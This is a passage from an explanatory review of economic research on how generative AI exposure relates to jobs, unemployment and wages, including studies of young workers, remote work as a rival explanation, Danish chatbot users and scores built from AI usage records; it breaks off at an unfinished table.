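|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Yes | not given |
| June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

Under the current definition, the gap widened by 4 points in eleven months. The other 2 points of the apparent rise from 13% to 19% come from the change in definition.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices, but it is less able to rule out other explanations, such as young people in exposed jobs happening to work for firms that were doing badly. The estimates that adjust for this still point to a decline, but their precision varies between samples. They also changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen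 (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well it generalises.

### Trends before ChatGPT

Employment in more and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT was released. During the pandemic, young people in office jobs were more likely to keep their jobs than those in shops or restaurants, and by mid-2020 employment in the most exposed quintile had risen by 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the remaining 17 or so took the most exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018–19.

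That reversal was complete by November 2022, so it cannot by itself explain the later decline. Still, the swing of 13 points in each direction happened without chatbots, so other factors can also make these groups diverge by that much.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that a passing shock should have faded by now, but the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The continued widening is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring can widen such a gap for years. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. Every year, employers hire 25 people aged 22, and 25 workers turn 26 and leave the age group. If employers cut hiring once, to 20 a year, the number of young workers falls by five a year for four years, then stays at 80.

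The gap in this example grows for four years even though nothing changes after the first cut. In reality, people also join at 24 or leave at 23, which shortens the adjustment. Even so, a lasting change in hiring in 2022 or 2023 could explain some of the widening up to 2026. It would be a poor explanation for a gap that was still growing in 2028.

### Interest rates and education

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and might have stopped hiring in the exposed occupations. To test this and other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for characteristics of occupations in the regression. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25. The margins of error are 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

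| Controls | Gap, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 | ±8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and graduates together | −8.0 | ±11 |

Accounting for interest rates made almost no difference to the estimate. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so rising rates should if anything have narrowed the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also changed the estimate little, which suggests that the gap does not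 only reflect a slump in technology hiring.

Education matters far more, since controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap. With all three controls, the estimate is compatible with no gap or with one as large as the original. Exposure and education are hard to separate in these data because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates.

Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. Language models are good at reproducing written knowledge, which is also much of what universities teach. If the share of graduates mainly reflects this kind of knowledge, controlling for it removes part of AI's effect, and the smaller estimate is too low. If graduates instead had problems unrelated to AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

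The evidence is mixed when occupations are split by the share of workers with degrees. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, so education cannot be the whole explanation. Where more than 70% have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, with much smaller differences by exposure. The score was therefore least informative for the graduate jobs that dominate the public debate.

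### ADP's clients and the rest of the country

ADP's clients in the sample tend to be large firms, and they employ more people in exposed occupations than the average US employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Among young workers, the gap in employment change between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey's gap could be due to chance.

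| Sector | Gap in ADP sample | Gap in national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |

The two sources agree closely on professional and financial firms. In schools, hospitals and government, however, the survey shows employment of young workers growing much faster in exposed occupations. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, because unweighted counts of respondents give an overall gap of 4.7 points instead of 2.2. Even so, the survey does not support applying the 19% to all young Americans. The survey data end in 2024, so they cannot show whether the national gap has widened since.

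### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI exposure have partly measured the effect of remote work. A firm that hires a beginner also has to use some of an experienced worker's time:

value of a junior = value of the junior's work − cost of the senior's time

Suppose a junior analyst does $200 of work a day, and supervising them takes a tenth of the day of a senior analyst whose time is worth $800 a day. The junior adds $120 after subtracting $80 for supervision. If remote supervision takes a fifth of the senior's day, the junior adds $40. Remote workers may also learn more slowly, which would make them less valuable to the firm later. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which female software engineers received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, with the largest gains for younger workers.

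The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Records of 243 million new hires, taken mostly from online CVs, show what share went into junior positions, and 407 million job adverts show what share required no more than three years' experience. By the end of the period, the junior share of hires was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

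Lambert and Schindler measured AI exposure with the 2023 language-model score, and remote-work exposure with the share of an occupation's job adverts in 2021–22 that offered remote or hybrid work. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

### How one exposure can stand in for another

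When two possible causes affect the same occupations and a study includes only one, the estimated effect of that one will include some of the other's effect. This is called omitted-variable bias. Lambert and Schindler compare construction carpenters, whose remote-work exposure is one standard deviation below average, with financial analysts, who are one standard deviation above. Their estimates imply that by 2025 the share of new hires who were senior rather than junior had risen by about 5 percentage points for analysts relative to carpenters. The share of adverts requiring more than three years' experience had risen by about 3 points on the same comparison.

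Analysts are also much more exposed to AI than carpenters, so comparing only these two occupations can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Occupations that rank high on one and low on the other are more informative. The payroll study gives bank tellers as an example of high AI exposure without remote work, and lawyers as an example of remote work with low AI exposure. The table gives invented changes in the junior share of hires, in percentage points.

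| Occupation | AI exposure | Remote-work exposure | If only AI matters | If only remote work matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | Low | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Financial analysts | High | High | −5 | −5 |
| Bank tellers | High | Low | −5 | 0 |
| Lawyers | Low | High | 0 | −5 |

A regression that includes both AI exposure and remote work in effect relies on occupations like the tellers and lawyers. In Lambert and Schindler's data on occupations within states or regions, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure lowered the junior share of hires by 1.34 points when AI exposure was included on its own, but by only 0.41 points when remote work was added. The effect of remote work fell less, from 1.69 to 1.42 points.

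The difference between the two AI estimates is the omitted-variable bias. Lambert and Schindler's figures imply that remote-work exposure rises by about 0.655 standard deviations for every standard deviation of AI exposure, so:

AI effect when estimated alone = −0.41 + 0.655 × (−1.42) = −1.34

By this calculation, remote work accounted for about 70% of the apparent effect of AI. Comparing broad occupations within firms gave a similar result, with the AI effect falling from 1.59 to 0.45 points. For job adverts, the estimated effect of AI changed sign.

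### How strong the case for remote work is

The calculation assumes that both exposures are measured equally well. If one is measured less accurately, part of its effect tends to show up in the estimate for the other. The remote-work measure is based on what employers offered, whereas the AI measure is based on a language model's estimates of what might save time. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and found that random error in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But different AI models rate the same occupations in systematically different ways, which a simulation of random error doesn't cover.

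Lambert and Schindler also tested actual adoption of remote work by comparing employers with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. The share of hires or adverts for less experienced people later fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more at employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 than at those that had not. This is better evidence than exposure alone. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Lambert and Schindler had no equally broad measure of AI adoption, so the difference they found could include some of the effects of AI.

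Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply mainly that the gap remains after controlling for remote work. Using Lambert and Schindler's own measure as the control reduces it only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, as the earlier table shows. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, which remote work should not cause directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP data. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work.

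The dispute therefore seems to come more from the data than from the choice of controls. One possible reason is that the studies define "junior" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use a data provider's classification of the job's seniority. A 35-year-old who changes career and takes an entry-level job is junior only by the second definition. The simplest next step would be to apply both definitions to the same hires.

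The age pattern does little to show whether AI or remote work is responsible, because both explanations predict that beginners will suffer most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on their finding that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist them. The remote-work explanation does not obviously predict this difference.

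Data on individual firms' use of AI and remote work would do more than another exposure score to show which is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should fall at firms that adopted AI but kept people in the office. If remote work is the main cause, it should fall at remote firms that made little use of AI, and recover at firms that bring people back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not run this test because ADP removes firms' identities from its data. They found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Anthropic's Claude most, but those states may also have more remote work.

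Both causes could be operating at once. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and they limit their conclusion to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025.

### Young workers in France and Germany

French hiring data show a similar age pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen furthest in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the study's figures, which cover more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 points. The gap narrowed with age, to 3.8 points in an older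 group.

The French gap is almost the same size as the American 19%, but it is a gap in the number of people hired, whereas the payroll study measured the number employed. Hiring can fall without reducing employment if fewer people leave, and Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations had also declined.

They also found that total employment at firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This is some evidence against large job losses from adoption so far, but it does not show whether those firms hired fewer young people, because a firm can replace beginners with experienced staff without changing its size. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a drop of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. Attributing that drop to AI would require an estimate of how many people firms would have hired without it.

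The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) introduces an early indicator that tracks employment in occupations with high AI exposure in Germany. Employment of people starting their careers is falling in these occupations, while overall employment remains stable. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, sees no sign so far of broad job losses.

Similar results in other countries make it less likely that the American result is peculiar to ADP's clients. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because in many countries the same kinds of office job are exposed to both AI and remote work.

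### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. They chose June, July and August 2026 because AI use at work may have become widespread enough by then for its effects to show, and because many graduates start looking for work in those months.

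Recent graduates' unemployment rate is normally almost 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing summer 2026 with the preceding spring could make this rise look like an effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared summer 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They also used difference-in-differences to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

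Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not recently looked for one, whom Fairlie and Wu call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

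This result is consistent with the payroll study. If a graduate can't find work as a financial analyst and takes a job in a shop, an exposed occupation has one fewer young worker but the unemployment rate does not rise. The comparison with earlier summers would also miss much of an effect that built up gradually. The payroll data showed a gap of 15% by July 2025, so some of the summers Fairlie and Wu used as a baseline came after most of the gap had opened.

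The survey is also small for this purpose. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results for narrow age and occupation groups were very noisy. The survey could therefore miss a moderate rise in graduate unemployment, though it would probably show a sudden collapse in the graduate job market.

Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to the availability of remote work. They found some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation better than the payroll study's.

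## Language-model exposure and employment, unemployment and pay overall

Workers under 26 are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their hiring may not change the figures for the workforce as a whole. In the payroll study, employment across all ages in the most exposed occupations was still growing in 2026. Other studies have compared exposure scores with unemployment, hours and pay across the workforce, and a Danish study compared chatbot users with non-users. Their results conflict, partly because they compare different groups.

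### Five scores and several outcomes

In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), of the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, used five scores to look for signs of displacement in the Current Population Survey. The scores were AI Occupational Exposure, the human and GPT-4 ratings of the 2023 language-model score, a similar score rated by GPT-3.5, and Webb's patent score for AI.

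The study's main results use AI Occupational Exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed fifth.

There was also little sign of displaced workers retiring or changing occupation instead. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force within a year, and the share who did so had been roughly flat since 2022. They changed occupation less often than before the pandemic, and fewer of them moved into less exposed work than in 2018. Employment in the industries with the most exposed workers kept growing.

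Less exposed workers tend to have less education and higher unemployment to begin with, and a slowdown usually hits such workers harder. A general cooling of the labour market could therefore have hidden a smaller effect of AI on exposed workers when the two groups' unemployment rates were compared.

The other scores gave broadly similar results, with two exceptions. Unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to everyone else by about 0.2 points with the GPT-4 ratings and about 0.3 points with the GPT-3.5 ratings. Eckhardt and Goldschlag consider these differences very small. However, both scores rate what language models can do, whereas AI Occupational Exposure dates from before chatbots, so the exceptions may be better evidence of chatbots' effects than the main result is.

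A difference of 0.2 points can also correspond to more job losses than it seems. Suppose AI eliminates 1% of exposed jobs evenly over two years, and each displaced worker finds other work after three months. About 0.04% of exposed workers lose their jobs each month, and three months' worth are unemployed at any time:

(1% / 24) × 3 = 0.125 percentage points

At that rate, AI would have to eliminate about 1.6% of exposed jobs to raise unemployment by 0.2 percentage points. A test that can detect a rise of 0.2 points but nothing smaller would therefore detect the loss of 5% of exposed jobs, but not 1%.

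Large job losses were unlikely in this period because few firms had adopted AI. In mid-2025, about 9% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they used it to produce goods or services. Roughly 95% of firms in such surveys reported no net effect on their employment, although 27% of the firms using AI had used it to replace some of their workers' tasks.

### Longer searches for work

More recent evidence shows a clearer rise in unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in these occupations were taking longer to find a new job, but workers were not leaving or losing their jobs at a faster rate.

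Unemployment depends on two flows. If s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work, the unemployment rate settles at:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

This simple version omits people who enter or leave the labour force. In the invented example below, slower job finding and faster job loss each raise unemployment by the same amount.

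| | Lose their job each month (s) | Find work each month (f) | Unemployment rate | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | 30% | 3.2% | 3.3 months |
| Slower job finding | 1% | 24% | 4.0% | 4.2 months |
| More job loss | 1.25% | 30% | 4.0% | 3.3 months |

Kaymak's finding matches the second row. Anyone who watched for layoffs, or assumed that a high exposure score means a high risk of dismissal, would have missed it.

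The result conflicts less with Eckhardt and Goldschlag's than it appears to. Their data stop in early 2025, none of their tests measured how quickly unemployed people found work, and their results for the two scores rated by language models were already in the same direction as this one. Fairlie and Wu's finding that graduate unemployment did not jump in 2026 came mainly from comparing graduates with other groups of people, rather than comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones.

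Slower job finding could have causes other than AI. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), two Richmond Fed economists attribute almost all of the recent rise in US unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. Job-finding rates fell most for people with stable work histories, and fell more in highly exposed occupations. But in a companion brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the decline in job finding since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

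Long-term unemployment also makes up a larger share of unemployment than before the pandemic in most age and education groups, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026). University graduates are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but the gap is shrinking.

A fall in job changes could explain Kaymak's result even without AI. When employed people stay in their jobs, they leave fewer vacancies for the unemployed. But this explanation works only if job changes fell more in exposed occupations than elsewhere.

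### Hours, part-time work and second jobs

An employer can also use less labour without changing the number of employees. If a firm cuts its clerks' week from 38 hours to 34, it uses 10.5% less of their labour, but employment and unemployment stay the same.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) looked at hours as well as jobs, using an exposure score that rises as AI improves. Dominski and Lee asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could do at five stages of development, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents that work with little supervision. Customer service representatives, for example, scored about 50% for early language models and more than 80% for models that can reason step by step.

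They then compared the rise in each occupation's score with changes in the Current Population Survey between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Where exposure rose more, employment fell, unemployment rose and people worked fewer hours in their main job. Among some groups of workers, full-time work also declined and more people held second jobs. Unemployment rose mostly in the first year and employment fell mostly in the second.

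This is nearly the opposite of Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main result, though both papers use the same survey and almost the same years. One likely reason is that they use different exposure scores. Another is that Dominski and Lee relate outcomes to the rise in exposure, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag group workers by their level of exposure.

Using the rise in exposure does not rule out other causes. AI's abilities have improved most at office tasks, so an occupation whose score rose sharply is likely to be an office occupation, and other changes affecting office work could still explain the results. The ratings of earlier stages also involve hindsight, because models available in 2025 produced them.

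The survey is too small to measure most individual occupations well. For an occupation with 100 respondents and an unemployment rate of 4%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the pattern across many occupations is more credible than the figure for any one of them. Dominski and Lee leave out the smallest occupations and report that their results hold with different cut-offs, but their estimates for pay are noisy.

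### Changes within firms

Exposed occupations could also shrink because they are common at firms that are doing badly. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, used online CVs up to October 2025 to compare more and less exposed workers at the same large firms in the United States and the European Union. Early-career employment fell after 2022 in both regions, and it fell further in more exposed groups. With firm-wide changes removed, the declines were similar in size in the two regions.

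They also found that people at different levels of seniority in the same occupation fared differently, a difference that a single score for the occupation cannot predict. In Europe, the decline linked to exposure was more closely related to entry-level jobs, while in the United States it was concentrated in large, highly exposed occupational groups.

Removing firm-wide changes can also remove part of AI's effect. Suppose a translation agency loses half its customers to chatbots and cuts half the staff in every job, from translators to cleaners. Exposed and unexposed jobs have fallen by the same proportion, so a comparison within the firm gives an effect of zero.

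The study's preferred score may also partly reflect the outcome it is meant to predict. It is based on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, weighted by how much of the working day each task takes, and that coverage could include reports of hiring cuts. The score's correlation with the 2023 language-model score is only 0.58.

Losses in exposed occupations need not reduce a firm's total employment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, but that some of the loss is offset when exposure is concentrated in particular tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. A simple average misses this difference, since it gives a score of 0.5 both to an occupation in which AI can do half of the tasks completely and to one in which it can do half of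 every task. Hampole and colleagues also found that growth at firms adopting AI offset much of the fall in demand for exposed occupations, so the overall effect on employment was modest.

### Pay in exposed occupations

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of an effect on pay, although its method changed between versions. It compares US firms by how exposed their workforces were in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, starting pay for new positions fell by 4.5% at more exposed firms relative to the least exposed fifth. But the average education of new junior and mid-level staff also fell at exposed firms, which could lower starting pay even if pay for a given worker stayed the same.

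The new version, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), instead compares occupations within the same industry or firm. It covers only knowledge-intensive industries, such as finance and professional services, and adjusts for remote work. The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of the 2023 language-model score with one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay, after inflation | Year | Pay in the more exposed occupation, relative to the less exposed one |
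|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job adverts | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |

These changes are relative, so they do not mean that employers cut anyone's pay. If pay rose by 10% in the less exposed occupation, a relative decline of 4.9% would still leave a rise of 4.6% in the more exposed one.

The contrast is also extreme, roughly between cleaners and office staff, because some occupations in these industries have exposure close to zero. Half of all employment has exposure scores between 0.334 and 0.576. By the study's estimate for 2025, moving from the bottom to the top of that range would lower median pay by about 2%.

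Azar and colleagues detected no change in employment. But employment in a narrow occupation within one industry usually varies much more from year to year than median pay does, so a fall in employment of several percent could probably go undetected in the same data.

The rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved directly from one job to another also fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level, relative to less exposed workers. The number leaving for long spells without work did not increase. Azar and colleagues infer that exposed workers have fewer good alternatives, so employers can pay them less. This fits Kaymak's finding that unemployed people from exposed occupations take longer to find work.

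The effect on pay was largest in junior positions, at about 7.5%, but workers over 40 in those positions were affected as well as younger ones. If AI is the cause, its effect on pay covers a wider age range than the employment gap in the payroll study, which was among young workers.

The size of these estimates is uncertain. The starting-pay figures come partly from a model that predicts pay from details such as job title and location. The payroll study, which used employers' own records, found no clear relationship between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. For median pay, the margins of error allow for shocks to a whole industry but not for shocks to one occupation across many industries. If accountants' pay fell everywhere for some other reason, the calculation would count each industry's accountants as separate evidence. The estimated gap in median pay also shrank from 6.7%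 in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, which is odd because AI use was growing.

Comparing sectors gives the opposite result. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, uses records covering more than 95% of US employers and reports that output, employment and wages grew strongly in more exposed sectors between 2017 and 2024. Both results could be right, since average pay can rise in a growing consulting industry while its analysts fall behind its other staff. But the gains began well before ChatGPT, so it is hard to attribute them to chatbots. They may mostly reflect the long growth of industries that employ many office workers.

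### Danish workers who used chatbots

All of these studies infer AI's effect from what it could do, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked people whether they used it. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

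The survey covers 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks, all chosen partly because they count as exposed on the 2023 score. Its main comparisons therefore test whether using AI changed anything for people in exposed jobs, not whether the score ranks occupations correctly.

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and about 4% more if it did not. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT was released. Since then, earnings and hours have changed by about the same amount for users and non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations individually, though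 those estimates are less precise.

An earlier version, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%, a tighter limit than the 2026 version's. It also reported average time savings of 3%. If workers received a third of that as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1%, too little for the 2026 estimates to detect.

The records did show that chatbot users moved between occupations more than non-users. By December 2024, users had increased their work in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raise pay, because people often change occupation to earn more, and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation. The users who moved also went into more exposed occupations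 on average, but this is partly because the survey had selected people who worked in exposed occupations in mid-2024.

The content of work changed more than pay did. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where employers promoted the tools, compared with about 8% where employers did not. Many of these tasks involved checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing work. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

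### Why exposure and adoption give different answers

Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as in the United States, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had contrasted falling demand for novices in the United States with negligible effects in Denmark. The newer Danish results suggest that much of this contrast arose because the Danish research compared adopters with non-adopters, while the US research compared exposed jobs with less exposed ones.

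The invented examples below show how the two comparisons can give different results. In each, half of the workers in exposed occupations are at firms that have adopted AI, and employment in less exposed occupations does not change.

| What happens | Exposed jobs at adopting firms | Exposed jobs at other firms | Effect by exposure | Effect by adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers where firms use it | −4% | 0% | −2 points | −4 points |
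| All firms hire less for exposed jobs | −4% | −4% | −4 points | 0 |
| Adopters win customers from other firms | +3% | −3% | 0 | +6 points |

The Danish results for young workers look like the second row. Firms might all be hiring less, whether or not they have adopted AI yet, because they expect it to take over the work. They might also be responding to something unrelated to AI, such as the spread of remote work. The adoption study makes it less likely that chatbots already in use caused the decline, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

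Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-adopters were small. As one check, they show that the 11 exposed occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%. This is close to a test of exposure across the whole workforce, but not a very sensitive one. If hours in these occupations fell by 1% and other hours did not change, their share of hours would drop only to about 19.8%. A 5% fall would bring it to 19.2%.

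Comparing workplaces also understates the effect of chatbots, because many people use them without encouragement. About 41% of workers had used one at work where the employer took no initiative, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged it. If chatbot use reduced the labour a firm needed from each user by 5%, this 35-point difference in use would lower the firm's total labour needs by only 1.75% (0.35 × 5%), which is within the 2% that the study cannot rule out.

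The comparison of individual workers also leaves out people who lost a job in one of the 11 occupations in 2023 and moved to other work, because everyone in the 2024 sample still worked in one of those occupations in mid-2024. The workplace comparison includes jobs that disappeared, so it is the better test of displacement.

An exposure score avoids these selection problems because researchers can assign it to every worker, including the unemployed. But workers in the same occupation get the same score whether their firm bans chatbots or gives them to all its staff. The score also cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that affect the same occupations, whereas the Danish study compares people within an occupation.

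Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The Danish records end in December 2024, and adoption has grown since. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Timing cannot explain all of the difference in pay, however, because Azar and colleagues estimated a large gap in the United States for 2024, the same year in which Danish chatbot users' earnings showed no effect.

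## Scores built from records of AI use

The Danish researchers had to ask workers whether they used chatbots. AI companies have records of what people do with their products, and researchers at Anthropic and Microsoft have turned these records into scores for occupations. These scores reflect tasks that people already do with AI, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated which tasks a language model could speed up in principle.

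### Matching conversations to work

AI companies usually do not know a user's job, so they infer the kind of work from the text of the conversation. For the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude, software matches each conversation to the closest task description in O\*NET (Yin and Ogut, *Who Uses AI?*, 2026).

The task description closest to a conversation is often very general. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat records with a representative survey of US workers and found that too many conversations in the records were classified under generic activities. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include this task.

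Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to all the relevant items on a list of 332 work activities that many occupations share. They also separated what the user wanted from what the AI did. If a technician asks how to reset a router, the user's goal is to maintain equipment, but the AI's action is to explain something. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no work activities in common.

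An AI model, GPT-4o, did the matching. Its chance-corrected agreement with human raters was 0.40. The human raters' agreement with each other was only 0.51, evidently because the boundaries between activities are hard to draw.

Tomlinson and colleagues then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and it adds:

importance in the occupation × share of conversations completed × share in which Copilot could do at least a moderate part of the activity

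Suppose answering customers' questions makes up 30% of an occupation by importance. If Copilot completes the task in 80% of conversations involving this activity and could do a moderate part of the activity in half of them, the activity adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the occupation's score.

Among groups of occupations, media and communication workers have the highest average score (0.38) and forestry and conservation workers the lowest (0.03). The absolute scores mean little because Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold to spread out the occupations' scores. The ranking can also differ sharply from that of other scores. The group that includes paralegals scores 0.06, the same as agricultural workers, but the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that fits Claude records gives paralegals 0.86.

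### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how the user works with Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the five patterns:

| Pattern | What the user does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task for Claude to complete | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and makes small corrections | Automation |
| Iteration | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Augmentation |
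| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

By that paper's count, automation made up about 40% of conversations in the consumer app in August 2025 and about 70% of use through the API, the interface that lets companies build Claude into their own software. These shares depend on the counting method, and Anthropic's September 2025 report gave higher figures of about 50% and 77%.

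These labels describe a conversation, not its effect on anyone's job. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter that would otherwise have gone unread is automating a task, but no translator has lost work. A programmer who uses Claude to solve a problem in half the usual time is augmenting their work, but their employer may now need fewer programmers. The same caution applies to the payroll study's finding that young workers' employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks.

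The labels also depend on the product. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the ordinary apps but a single prompt in Claude Code, where Claude works more independently. As people switch to such tools, the measured share of automation will rise even if they keep producing the same things.

### Observed exposure

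Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined these records with the 2023 language-model score. The two Anthropic economists call the result observed exposure, and they calculate it in four steps:

1. Keep only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible, either for a chatbot alone or with added software.
2. Count a task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Personal use does not count, and it makes up about 35% of conversations in the ordinary apps even on weekdays.
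3. Give automated use full weight and augmentation half weight.
4. Average the tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes.

Here is the calculation for the permit clerk, with invented working times and usage:

| Task | Share of time | Feasible? | Use on Claude | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
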